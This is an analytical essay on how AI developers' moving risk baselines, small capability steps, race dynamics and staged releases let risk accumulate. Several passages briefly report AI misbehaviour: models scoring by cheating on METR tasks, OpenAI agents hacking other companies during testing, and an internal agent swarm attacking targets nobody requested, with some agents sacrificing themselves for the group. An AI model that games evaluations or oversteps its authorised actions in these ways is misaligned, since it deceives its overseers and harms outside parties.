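Whether a new model looks acceptable depends on what its developer compares it with. A capability step is the gap between a new model and a baseline, which could be the developer's own previous model, the best model anyone sells, or the models that existed on a fixed date.

### Ten steps of 0.8 points

Suppose firms A and B start level and take turns releasing models, one every two months. Each model is 0.8 points riskier than the last, where a point is $1 billion a year of expected harm to outsiders. Both firms follow a rule that allows any model up to 1 point riskier than the best one already available.

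| Release | Month | Firm | Above the best model available | Above the firm's own last model | Above the starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6 | A | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 12 | B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 14 | A | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 20 | B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 8.0 |

After ten releases, risk is up 8 points, and neither firm has broken the 1-point rule. A fixed ceiling of 5 points above the risk at the starting date would have stopped the seventh release. If the 1-point rule had compared each new model with the same firm's last model, it would have stopped the second release, because B's new model was two steps ahead of its last one.

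A single jump of 8 points would have failed the moving rule too, although it ends at the same level as the small steps. The rule limits the size of each step but not the number of steps, so a firm with an 8-point model ready could release it by first selling weakened versions, each one point stronger than the last. A percentage rule has the same flaw, since ten steps of 10% each multiply the risk by about 2.6.

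Moving baselines can work well in other industries. GovAI mentions in a footnote a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This principle allows no increase in danger, so each safer train makes the standard stricter. The rule in the example gets looser with each release because it allows an increase of 1 point every time.

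The companies know about this problem. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warned of "risk creep", in which models that each add a little risk together add a lot. It also pointed out that one irresponsible release moves the baseline for everyone. If a third firm released a 5-point model in month three, the rule would let A and B go straight to 6.

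But the forum also saw drawbacks in a fixed date. A firm that uses one could fall behind less careful rivals, and might not be able to keep using it without an industry-wide standard. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison with 2023 gradually becomes less informative.

In June 2025 the forum's members used different baselines. Anthropic compared what a model could do before safeguards with the world of 2023. Microsoft compared its models with the tools then available, including open-weight models, and Meta's definition of a dangerous model, described earlier, also took rivals' models into account. For Microsoft and Meta, the comparison becomes easier to pass whenever a rival releases a stronger model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers did not consistently state which kind of baseline they used. It recommends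 that they do, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if baselines shift, the total risk could rise without anyone detecting it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a baseline is even worse if it includes models a firm expects from its rivals. Each firm then behaves recklessly because it expects the other to. If A expects B's next model to add 1 point, the rule lets A add 2. B, expecting 2 from A, may add 3, and then A may add 4.

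One advantage of the moving rule is that restraint by one firm slows the other. Suppose A alone adopts the 5-point ceiling and stops before the seventh release. B can then compare its new models only with its own last one, and it releases every four months. Risk would reach 6.8 points after 20 months instead of 8, provided B didn't start releasing more often.

### What small steps do to rivals

Frequent small releases keep firms close together in capability. In the example, the leader is never more than 0.8 points ahead, and its rival passes it within two months. Close competition also leads to small releases, because a firm with close rivals can't wait until it has a large improvement to sell. The premises about rivals and small steps therefore support each other.

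Small steps also make it hard to say who is responsible for harm. Suppose a gang uses the tenth model to shut down a hospital's computers. B released that model, but can point out that it was only slightly riskier than A's ninth, which the gang would otherwise have used. A can say the same about its ninth model and B's eighth. All these statements may be true, and nobody is held responsible for the 8 points. Courts that hold every asbestos mine liable would probably reject these excuses, but a victim might still have to show what each model contributed.

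A firm may sincerely intend to stop before its models become dangerous, but when each release adds only 0.8 points, none is much more dangerous than the last. A manager who approved the sixth model will find it hard to explain why the seventh is different. Two firms that want to stop together face the same problem, because any line between the sixth and seventh models looks arbitrary. An arbitrary line can still work if somebody sets it in advance, as with speed limits.

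A small step gives a firm only a brief commercial advantage, so the firm has to keep renewing it. Suppose each new model is worth $1 more per task to users than the one before, and users run 10 million tasks a month. By the pricing formula given earlier, the firm one step ahead can charge $1 above cost until its rival's next release two months later, earning $20 million. If A skips a turn, it loses that $20 million, and B earns an extra $20 million by keeping the lead for those two months. B's next model is then three steps ahead of anything A sells. B can therefore charge $3 above cost and earn $40 million more than it otherwise would have, which brings its total gain to $60 million, three times A's loss.

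Still, $20 million is a small loss for a firm of this size, and A would regain the lead with its next model. If the steps were ten times as large and ten times as far apart, skipping a turn would cost A a hundred times as much, because it would give up ten times the margin for ten times as long. It would also prevent a hundred times as much harm, for the same reason. A firm that carefully weighed the harm against the money would therefore make the same choice whether the steps were large or small.

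Small capability steps probably affect the decision more through how people make it than through the basic incentives. Rules that judge each release separately let small steps through, and tests may not detect them. A firm is also unlikely to hold a difficult board meeting about a model that barely differs from the last one.

### How much accumulates in a year

The top score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without that ability had improved by 6 points a year. For scale, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

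Thirteen models set a record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. That is one every 53 days on average, close to the two months in the example, and the average gain was 2.2 points. The last five were:

| Released | Model | Score | 90% range | Gain on the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 |
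| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 |

*Scores as of 1 September 2026. They differ by a few tenths from the older figures given earlier.*

Each model's error range overlaps with that of the previous record holder, so a reader could reasonably doubt that any one of these releases was an improvement. But the range for Fable 5 lies entirely above the range for GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out only six months earlier.

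Not every capability step is small. In November 2026 Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record. The trend line was at about 168 for that date, so the model arrived roughly five months early. Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview was also a jump in the ability to find software flaws. The premise that steps are small fits the first half of 2026 well, but it fits the second half less well.

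Index points measure capability, and a small gain in capability can cause a large gain in risk. The simulated 32-step attack on a company network described earlier illustrates this, if we assume for simplicity that a model has the same independent chance of getting through each step. At 90% per step, the model completes the whole attack 3% of the time. At 95%, it succeeds 19% of the time, about six times as often. A firm that looked only at the small gain in per-step reliability would miss this increase in risk.

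#### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures pace by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, most of which involve software, and fits a curve that relates the time they took to the model's success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

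Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a time horizon grows by a little under half every two months, which may not sound alarming, but tenfold in a year.

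The growth rate of these time horizons seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less reliable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

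The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent a small or a large gain in capability, depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that capped each release at, say, a 50% longer horizon would permit capability gains of very different sizes at different points on the scale.

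Progress in ordinary work also looks slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual ones and 41 times as long as Google's. METR says its own tasks are cleaner than most paid work, since each has a clear goal and an automatic check on whether the model reached it. But many cyberattacks are clean in the same way, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked. The benchmarks may therefore exaggerate AI's usefulness for office work more than for hacking.

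METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

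A rule that limits the size of each release does little to prevent faster progress, because developers can release models more often. If A and B doubled their rate of progress but kept their release schedule, each step would be 1.6 points and the rule would block it. If they instead released a model every month, each step would still be 0.8 points, and the rule would let risk rise by 9.6 points a year.

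### Whether testing can keep up

A basic capability test only just fits between releases. METR runs a model on each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Staff then look for runs where the model scored by cheating, and check that it had enough tokens to finish. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. With a new record every 53 days, a firm that waited two weeks for the result would give up about a quarter of its time in the lead.

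Evaluators don't have the staff to do this for every release. In August 2026 METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, all released in April, as lacking a time horizon. METR says it has limited capacity and can't promise to cover every notable model.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its page, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Harder tasks take longer to prepare because evaluators have to pay skilled people to spend days on each one. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a new set of tasks that can measure horizons up to four times as long as today's best will last about seven months.

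Showing that a model is dangerous takes longer than measuring its general capability. Trials like Anthropic's laboratory tests for biological weapons are so slow that a firm has to decide about a new model using results for an old one. That is reasonable if the new model is only slightly better, but after several releases the tested model is no longer close to the one on sale.

A fixed baseline helps because a year's progress is much easier to detect than two months' worth. A firm could make a quick check at each release and, once or twice a year, run a thorough comparison with a model from a fixed date. The thorough test would catch what the quick checks had missed, but too late to stop the releases in between, so the firm would have to be willing to withdraw a model or add safeguards afterwards.

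### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has long defended releasing models step by step. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, its chief executive Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition to very capable AI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening. It also lets the company learn from weaker systems, so it doesn't have only one chance to get things right. Altman wrote that the balance between the benefits and risks of release could shift as models became more dangerous, and that OpenAI would then change its plans.

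Extending the example shows the benefit. Suppose banks, software companies and the developers themselves respond to each release, and within two months they remove half of the risk it added. Each release then adds a net 0.4 points, and risk peaks at 4.4 points when the tenth model comes out. Now suppose the firms keep their models secret and release the tenth one with no warning. Risk goes from 0 to 8 points overnight. If a society can cope with 5 points at once but not with 8, secrecy causes a disaster that gradual release would have avoided.

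Gradual release does more total harm over those 20 months because the risk begins earlier. Adding up each month's risk gives 48 point-months for the gradual path and 12 for the sudden one. Gradual release is still better if the worst harms come from overwhelming people's ability to respond, but worse if harm just adds up, as it does with routine fraud. Gradual release also lets users benefit from the models sooner, which might outweigh the extra fraud.

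*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be harmful, in a society that learns about the danger over time. In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows along with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because people have more to lose before they know whether it is safe.

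Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the answer depends on how people learn about harms. If they can discover harms only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting, and there is a case for adopting it sooner to find the problems. The case is stronger if they can reverse the adoption.

Secrecy could also undermine a joint slowdown, just as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* found that longer lags before deployment could. In the paper's model, the danger depends on how far the most capable AI model is above a safety threshold, which represents things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions. The threshold rises at a fixed speed. Firms can advance along with it at no risk, but once they are above it, they face a chance of disaster until it catches up, even if they pause.

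In that model, whether defences improve as fast as capability seems to matter more than whether steps are small. The two firms in the example add 4.8 points a year. If defences improve by 3 points a year, the firms are 3 points ahead after 20 months and would have to pause for a year to let defences catch up. Releasing in smaller steps doesn't change either speed by itself, so it helps only if defenders learn something from each release that they couldn't have learned otherwise.

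### What gradual release needs in order to work

People can learn from mild failures only if the harm shows up early, is reversible and leads to a response before the next model arrives. Some AI harms meet these conditions and others clearly don't.

If a slightly better model leads to slightly more invoice fraud, somebody will probably notice and react. Victims notice missing money within weeks, and their losses are painful but limited. Banks can add checks, and the developer can see suspicious use and cut off the customer.

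Biological weapons fail the test badly. Suppose a group needs two years to prepare an attack with an AI model's help. All ten releases in the example would come out before the first attack, and developers could mistake the clean record for evidence of safety. A clean record is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have caused an incident by then. The first failure could also kill a great many people, so developers may never have a mild one to learn from.

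Hacking falls between the two. Many break-ins are small, and defenders can repair the flaw once they find it. But a careful attacker can stay hidden for months, and a repair protects only those who install it. The harm is also harder to reverse if the model is open-weight.

The events of summer 2026 are a discouraging test of whether a response arrives in time. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies. This was close to an ideal warning, because it was early and public and the harm was apparently survivable. By the end of September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all spoken in favour of slowing the frontier, though the break-ins may not have been the reason. But Anthropic and OpenAI didn't wait for a response before releasing more models. They launched six in September alone, although most of these made existing capability cheaper,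 as described earlier.

For gradual release to work, the public must also see roughly what the firms have. If a firm sells small improvements every two months while its internal models get far ahead, customers and governments will be adapting to models much weaker than the ones that exist. The small public steps may even mislead them into thinking that progress is slow.

A firm can hold back a model from broad release and still publish its test results, tell the government what it can do, or let the maintainers of important software use it first. These steps would give defenders much of the warning that a release would. They would teach less about how ordinary people misuse the model, since few ordinary people would have it. That could be a serious loss in the case of fraud, but very little about biological weapons is worth learning by selling a model and waiting to see how people misuse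 it.

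## When holding back pays

A disaster bad enough to shut down the AI industry would cost a developer all its future profit, so even a firm that cares only about profit has some reason to go slowly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* works out when that reason is strong enough to restrain two competing firms without an agreement or a law.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the paper's model, each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by less, with its rival's, so both earn more when they advance together.

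The danger depends only on the leading firm's capability, so a firm that slows down makes the world safer only until a rival passes it.

The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, when both firms are at the threshold, they rise with it. If one gets ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides how far to go before it stops and waits.

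Here is an example with invented numbers. Going at full speed adds 0.5 a year to the growth rate of a firm's own profit, and a rival going at full speed subtracts 0.3. Firms discount future profit at 0.3 a year, and the threshold rises at 0.6 of full speed. If both firms pace, profit grows by 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.12 a year, and the firm is worth

1 / (0.30 − 0.12) = 5.56

times its current annual profit. If both race, profit grows by 0.20 a year, but a disaster may end it. Let the hazard *h* be the yearly rate of disaster when the leader is above the threshold, and suppose it is the same however far above the leader gets. Racing is then worth

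1 / (0.30 − 0.20 + *h*)

times current profit. The two are equal when *h* is 0.08.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.56 | 6.67 | Racing |
| 0.10 | 5.56 | 5.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.15 | 5.56 | 4.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 5.56 | 2.86 | Pacing |

The middle columns compare both firms pacing with both firms racing, but each firm can choose only its own speed. Whether a firm benefits from holding back therefore depends on how its rival responds.

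Suppose the firms are level on the threshold and one starts to race. Under the pacing profile, the other races too because it is now behind, so neither gains a lead. At a hazard of 0.10, moving from joint pacing to joint racing lowers the first firm's value from 5.56 to 5, so it has no reason to start. At 0.05 the move raises its value, and no threat can keep it pacing because it can secure at least 6.67 by racing, whatever its rival does.

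Racing can also sustain itself. If a firm on the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down, dropping from full speed to 0.6 avoids all danger until the rival catches up, but gives up 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 a year of profit growth. The firm should slow down only if the hazard is above 0.20. When the hazard is between 0.08 and 0.20, both firms would prefer to pace together, but each should race if it expects the other to race regardless, much as in the stag hunt described earlier.

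When safety progresses faster, a firm loses less growth by slowing to the threshold's speed. If the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.6, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.08 to 0.04 and from 0.20 to 0.10.

#### What it costs to slow down first

A leader can pace to test whether its rival will reciprocate. Suppose the hazard is 0.10, the leader is on the threshold, and its rival would need three months to catch up if the leader paced. By the paper's formulas, the leader is worth 5 times its current profit if it races on, 5.39 times if it paces and its rival joins in after catching up, and 4.88 times if its rival keeps racing and the leader starts racing again once they are level. A failed attempt therefore costs the leader 2.4% of its value, so it should try pacing if it thinks there is at least a 23% chance that its rival will reciprocate.

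This result is more encouraging than Kaplan's claim that restraint by one firm wouldn't help anyone. As in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm's caution can slow its rival. But restraint works only for a leader whose rival is close. If the rival would need more than about a year to catch up, the leader has too much to lose by waiting and should race, even if it is certain the rival would reciprocate. Close competition makes restraint easier here, although it made things worse in the earlier race models.

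Restraint also has to start early, because firms already above the threshold remain in danger while they pause and earn less than if they had kept going. At a hazard of 0.10, two equally capable firms should pause only if the threshold will catch up with them within about six months. If it will take longer, they race even under the pacing profile. The two firms in the earlier example of small steps would have needed a one-year pause, so on these numbers it was already too late for them to stop.

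### When firms can't see each other's models

So far we have assumed that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. A lag between building a model and deploying it makes cheating more tempting, because a cheater can build a lead in secret. With a one-year lag, that lead would raise the cheater's profit by about 13% for as long as both firms survive.

At a hazard of 0.10, pacing is worth 5.56, while cheating in this way is worth 5.29 if the lag is six months and 6.11 if it is two years. Pacing is worth more than cheating only if the lag is under about 11.5 months. This limit rises quickly with the hazard, from under six months at 0.09 to over four years at 0.15. Above 0.20, pacing is worth more however long the lag.

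But hidden development also makes a race harder to escape. If two equally advanced firms each expect the other to race, they can get stuck racing however high the hazard, because neither can make the world safer by falling behind.

The paper concludes that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting in outside evaluators. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, knowing rivals' capabilities usually made teams less careful. The results differ because those teams choose a level of safety once, while the firms in this paper can respond to what they see. The second assumption seems more realistic for AI developers, who release models every few months and watch each other closely.

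*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related race in which a firm that stops can't start again. If firms get only very noisy information about each other, news that one has stopped arrives too late for the other to reciprocate, and there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Good information rules out those equilibria, but each firm then wants to stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped. Trust matters too, because every equilibrium ends in disaster when firms have little confidence that their rivals are rational.

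Anthropic's position in 2026 roughly fits this picture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, whatever its rivals did, but said that limits on the pace of progress would require coordination across the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus as saying the same: Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but won't slow down unless they do. In the model, a firm in the middle range of hazard that doubts its rivals would make the same choice.

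### What the model leaves out

The hazard here is a rate per year, but people who worry about AI usually give a total probability. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Spread evenly over ten years, that is a hazard of 0.01 to 0.03, low enough that racing is more profitable on the numbers above. Spread over three years, it is 0.035 to 0.096, and only the top of that range is just high enough to make pacing more profitable. The cutoffs come from invented numbers, so we can't use them to tell which choice is more profitable for real AI developers. But the example shows that someone can take the danger very seriously and still find racing more profitable.

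In this model, a permanent government ban on both firms' products after an accident would count as a disaster even if no one died, because it would affect the firms the same way extinction would. Such a ban may be more likely than extinction.

In the model, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the people harmed. The model leaves out harms that don't put the firms out of business, so its firms have no reason to prevent the invoice fraud discussed earlier, or even a terrible attack that the industry would survive.

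This analysis assumes only two firms. With five, a single firm that thinks the hazard is low can push the frontier above the threshold for everyone. Open-weight developers may also be too far behind to care about the frontier but close enough to take customers from a leader that waits.

Development is free in the model, but real developers spend billions on it, so a real firm saves money by slowing down. The model also has no prices, so a firm that sells cheaply to everyone is the same in it as one that sells to a few customers at a high price. Unreleased AI systems are also harmless in the model, but OpenAI's agents hacked other companies during testing.

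### Ordinary business reasons

A firm that delays or restricts a model may be short of chips, or worried about lawsuits, its reputation or being copied. It usually isn't thinking about the end of its industry.

#### Scarce chips

A firm without enough capacity to serve everyone has to limit access. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sold the model without restriction to customers who paid by usage, but planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to buy credits to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again. The shortage was also expensive. Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic was renting capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month.

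Rationing of this kind does little to reduce harm, because the firm turns away the people who pay least for each task, who aren't necessarily the most dangerous. A criminal gang that pays by usage keeps its access. The restriction also ends once the firm gets more chips, whether or not its safeguards have improved.

#### Liability

The threat of lawsuits can make a firm hold back, but only up to what it can pay. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, for an expected harm of $1 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz. If a court took all of it after such a disaster, the firm's expected cost from the release would be $131 million, or 13% of the expected harm. Shareholders would also lose whatever else the company was worth, which strengthens the deterrent but doesn't remove the limit.

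*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and agrees with Amodei's argument that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulations. Both writers think this liability is necessary but insufficient. Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do, so a firm with safeguards as good as everyone else's may feel fairly secure, even if everyone's safeguards are poor. This liability therefore gives a firm a strong reason not to be the worst in the industry, but a weaker reason to wait when its rivals are releasing.

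#### Customers, staff and investors

A large company might avoid a developer whose model has just helped someone rob a bank. Caution can also attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to recruit joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says this nearly always makes those companies more interested in the practice. He says he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers. But Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want the job have a reason to name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

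Customers don't always reward caution, though. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so that it could detect attacks, and said it would not train on the data. Mowshowitz lists this policy among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular models and a strong model from OpenAI. Businesses want their own data kept confidential, so a measure that protects other people can make the product worse for them.

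The Pentagon dispute has also been expensive. In August a district court found the government's actions against Anthropic retaliatory, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the company's label as a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned investors that, however the case ends, customers may delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Investors could punish restraint as well. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might discount the stock because the company has to balance profit against a public benefit. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money for the next model. But shareholders would struggle to force Anthropic to sell something it wants to hold back. According to its prospectus, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general votes, and a trust with no financial stake can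 choose most of the board. The people in charge can therefore give up some profit, which managers of an ordinary public company often can't do for long.

#### Fear of being copied

A rival can't train on a model's answers until it can get them, so a firm may prefer to delay release. Suppose a new model earns $100 million a month from release until a rival matches it. The rival would take six months from now working alone, or four months from release if it copies. If the firm releases now, the rival catches up in month four and the firm earns $400 million. If it waits two months, the rival catches up in month six and the firm still earns $400 million, but two months later. Each further month of waiting costs it $100 million.

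Holding a model back to prevent copying pays only if the firm's lead would last six months without copying. A firm whose closed-model rivals are two weeks behind loses sales from the first day it waits. Anthropic chose a cheaper solution for Fable 5. When its filters detect what looks like an attempt to copy the model, an older one, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Copiers then learn from the weaker model while everyone else can buy the new one, so fear of copying gave Anthropic very little reason to hold Fable 5 back.

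### Using a model without selling it

A firm can profit from a model without selling it. Suppose chips are so scarce that a developer must choose between selling its new model and using it for the company's own research. Selling it would earn $100 million a month. If a month of research would bring the next model forward by six weeks, and that model would also earn $100 million a month, the firm would give up $100 million in sales to gain about $150 million. Holding the model back would also speed up progress at the frontier.

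Anthropic already gets a lot of value from models that few outsiders can use. Its scientists used Mythos 5, which outside the company is available only to vetted partners, to design proteins that might become drugs. The company said the model sped up parts of this work about tenfold, and that the work produced strong candidates for nine of 14 targets. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Anthropic's weaker Opus models about 80% of the time. A developer could eventually earn more from a drug than from selling the tokens used to design it.

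AI research is the more important use of a model in the race between developers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A firm that believes this would be foolish to leave a finished model idle. It might happily agree to delay sales, especially if the delay freed chips, but strongly resist any limit on internal use.

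Keeping a model inside the company stops criminals from renting it and rivals from training on its answers, but it doesn't prevent accidents. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If they behaved badly in that work, they could introduce flaws into the company's systems or into the training of later models. Nolan notes that the company fears losing sight of some of its own operations. Customers might notice if a released model wrote bad code, but nobody outside the company sees the work a model does internally.

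July's break-ins also came from internal testing. Amodei described a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

### Following without leading

A developer worried about racing could try to stay close to the frontier without advancing it, by releasing a new capability only after another developer had. It would keep its researchers, customers and place in discussions with governments.

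Many people in AI safety believed that Anthropic had promised something like this. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many tests, and people on LessWrong argued about what the company had said. Some recalled private assurances that it would not push the frontier forward, but investors had heard that the leading companies might get too far ahead for anyone to catch. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because there was no published promise to check.

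The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because a firm can have the best model and not sell it. Suppose two firms are far ahead of everyone else and each keeps an unreleased improvement in reserve. A newcomer would have to spend billions to match what they sell, knowing that they could respond by cutting prices or releasing something better. It might sensibly stay out, and the two leaders could earn good profits without pressing each other to release better models.

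That arrangement is fragile. Under the pricing formula given earlier, a firm that sells a $50 model and keeps a $60 one in reserve gives up $10 on every task. Its rival can also break the arrangement at any time by releasing the model it has held back. Investors are also unlikely to have put in billions of dollars on the understanding that the company would never sell a substantially better product than its main competitor.

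A strict follower does even worse, because it earns nothing above cost if its model is only as good as the leader's. It could survive if chips were scarce or customers disliked switching, but it would struggle to pay for the next training run. A close follower also speeds up the race, even though it never leads. If the leader's model is worth $50 and the best alternative improves from $40 to $49, the leader's margin falls from $10 to $1, and the leader can restore it only by releasing something better.

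Anthropic didn't remain a follower. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and two months later Fable 5.2 set its record on Epoch AI's index. The company's published promises also became more expensive to keep. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it first promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. By the time it dropped that promise in February 2026, a pause would have cost far more.

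Anthropic has always had another argument for being at the frontier. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's document on how it wants Claude to behave, which says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers focused on safety to be at the front. Amodei's second essay adds that a responsible company can lead its competitors to act more responsibly too, which he calls a "race to the top". He admits that this creates "a real tension", because the leader has the most influence but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

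In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to make AI safe. CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but expects its lead to be less than a month when it pauses. If that is right, Anthropic will have pushed the whole field forward for years and gained only a few weeks of extra safety work.

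Mowshowitz objects that a firm can raise other firms' safety standards from second place, or from a tie for first. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, though he thinks it works less well. Anthropic's history supports Mowshowitz here, since competitors followed its first safety framework in 2023, when its best model was still behind GPT-4.

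## Models that were withheld or released to a few

A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to sell to everyone can still offer it to the people best able to reduce the danger. If the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, those people are the software's maintainers, who can use it to fix flaws before criminals find them.

### Giving defenders a head start

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker in private and waits about 90 days before publishing. The maker needs that time because, after finding a flaw, an attacker only has to write an attack, while the maker has to write, test and ship a repair and then wait for users to install it. Capable AI models shorten this head start because anyone with such a model may find the same flaw independently. An attacker can also compare the repaired program with the old one and use the changes to write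 an attack, which used to take days or weeks and now takes hours.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) work out what happens if a developer restores defenders' head start by controlling who gets its newest model. In their game, defenders get the new model immediately, and attackers get it after a window whose length the developer chooses. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The developer can instead choose an embargo, in which neither side gets the model during the game's 48 weeks.

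Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw, and its chance of success depends on the AI it has. A finished attack does 1 unit of damage a week, reduced by the share of users who have installed the repair. That share reaches 100% nine weeks after the repair ships, which matches an industry average of 63 days for fixing a known flaw.

Nobody has measured the weekly chances of success. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, who estimated the chances from benchmark results and the developers' own test reports. These are the average estimates for two successive Anthropic models:

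| Step | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Write an attack | 14% | 26% |
| Turn a published repair into an attack | 17% | 29% |
| Write a repair | 24% | 31% |
| Test the repair | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average, so we can add up the average times of the steps for a single flaw. Shipping a tested repair takes one more week.

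| | Attack ready after | Repair shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo (both sides have Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
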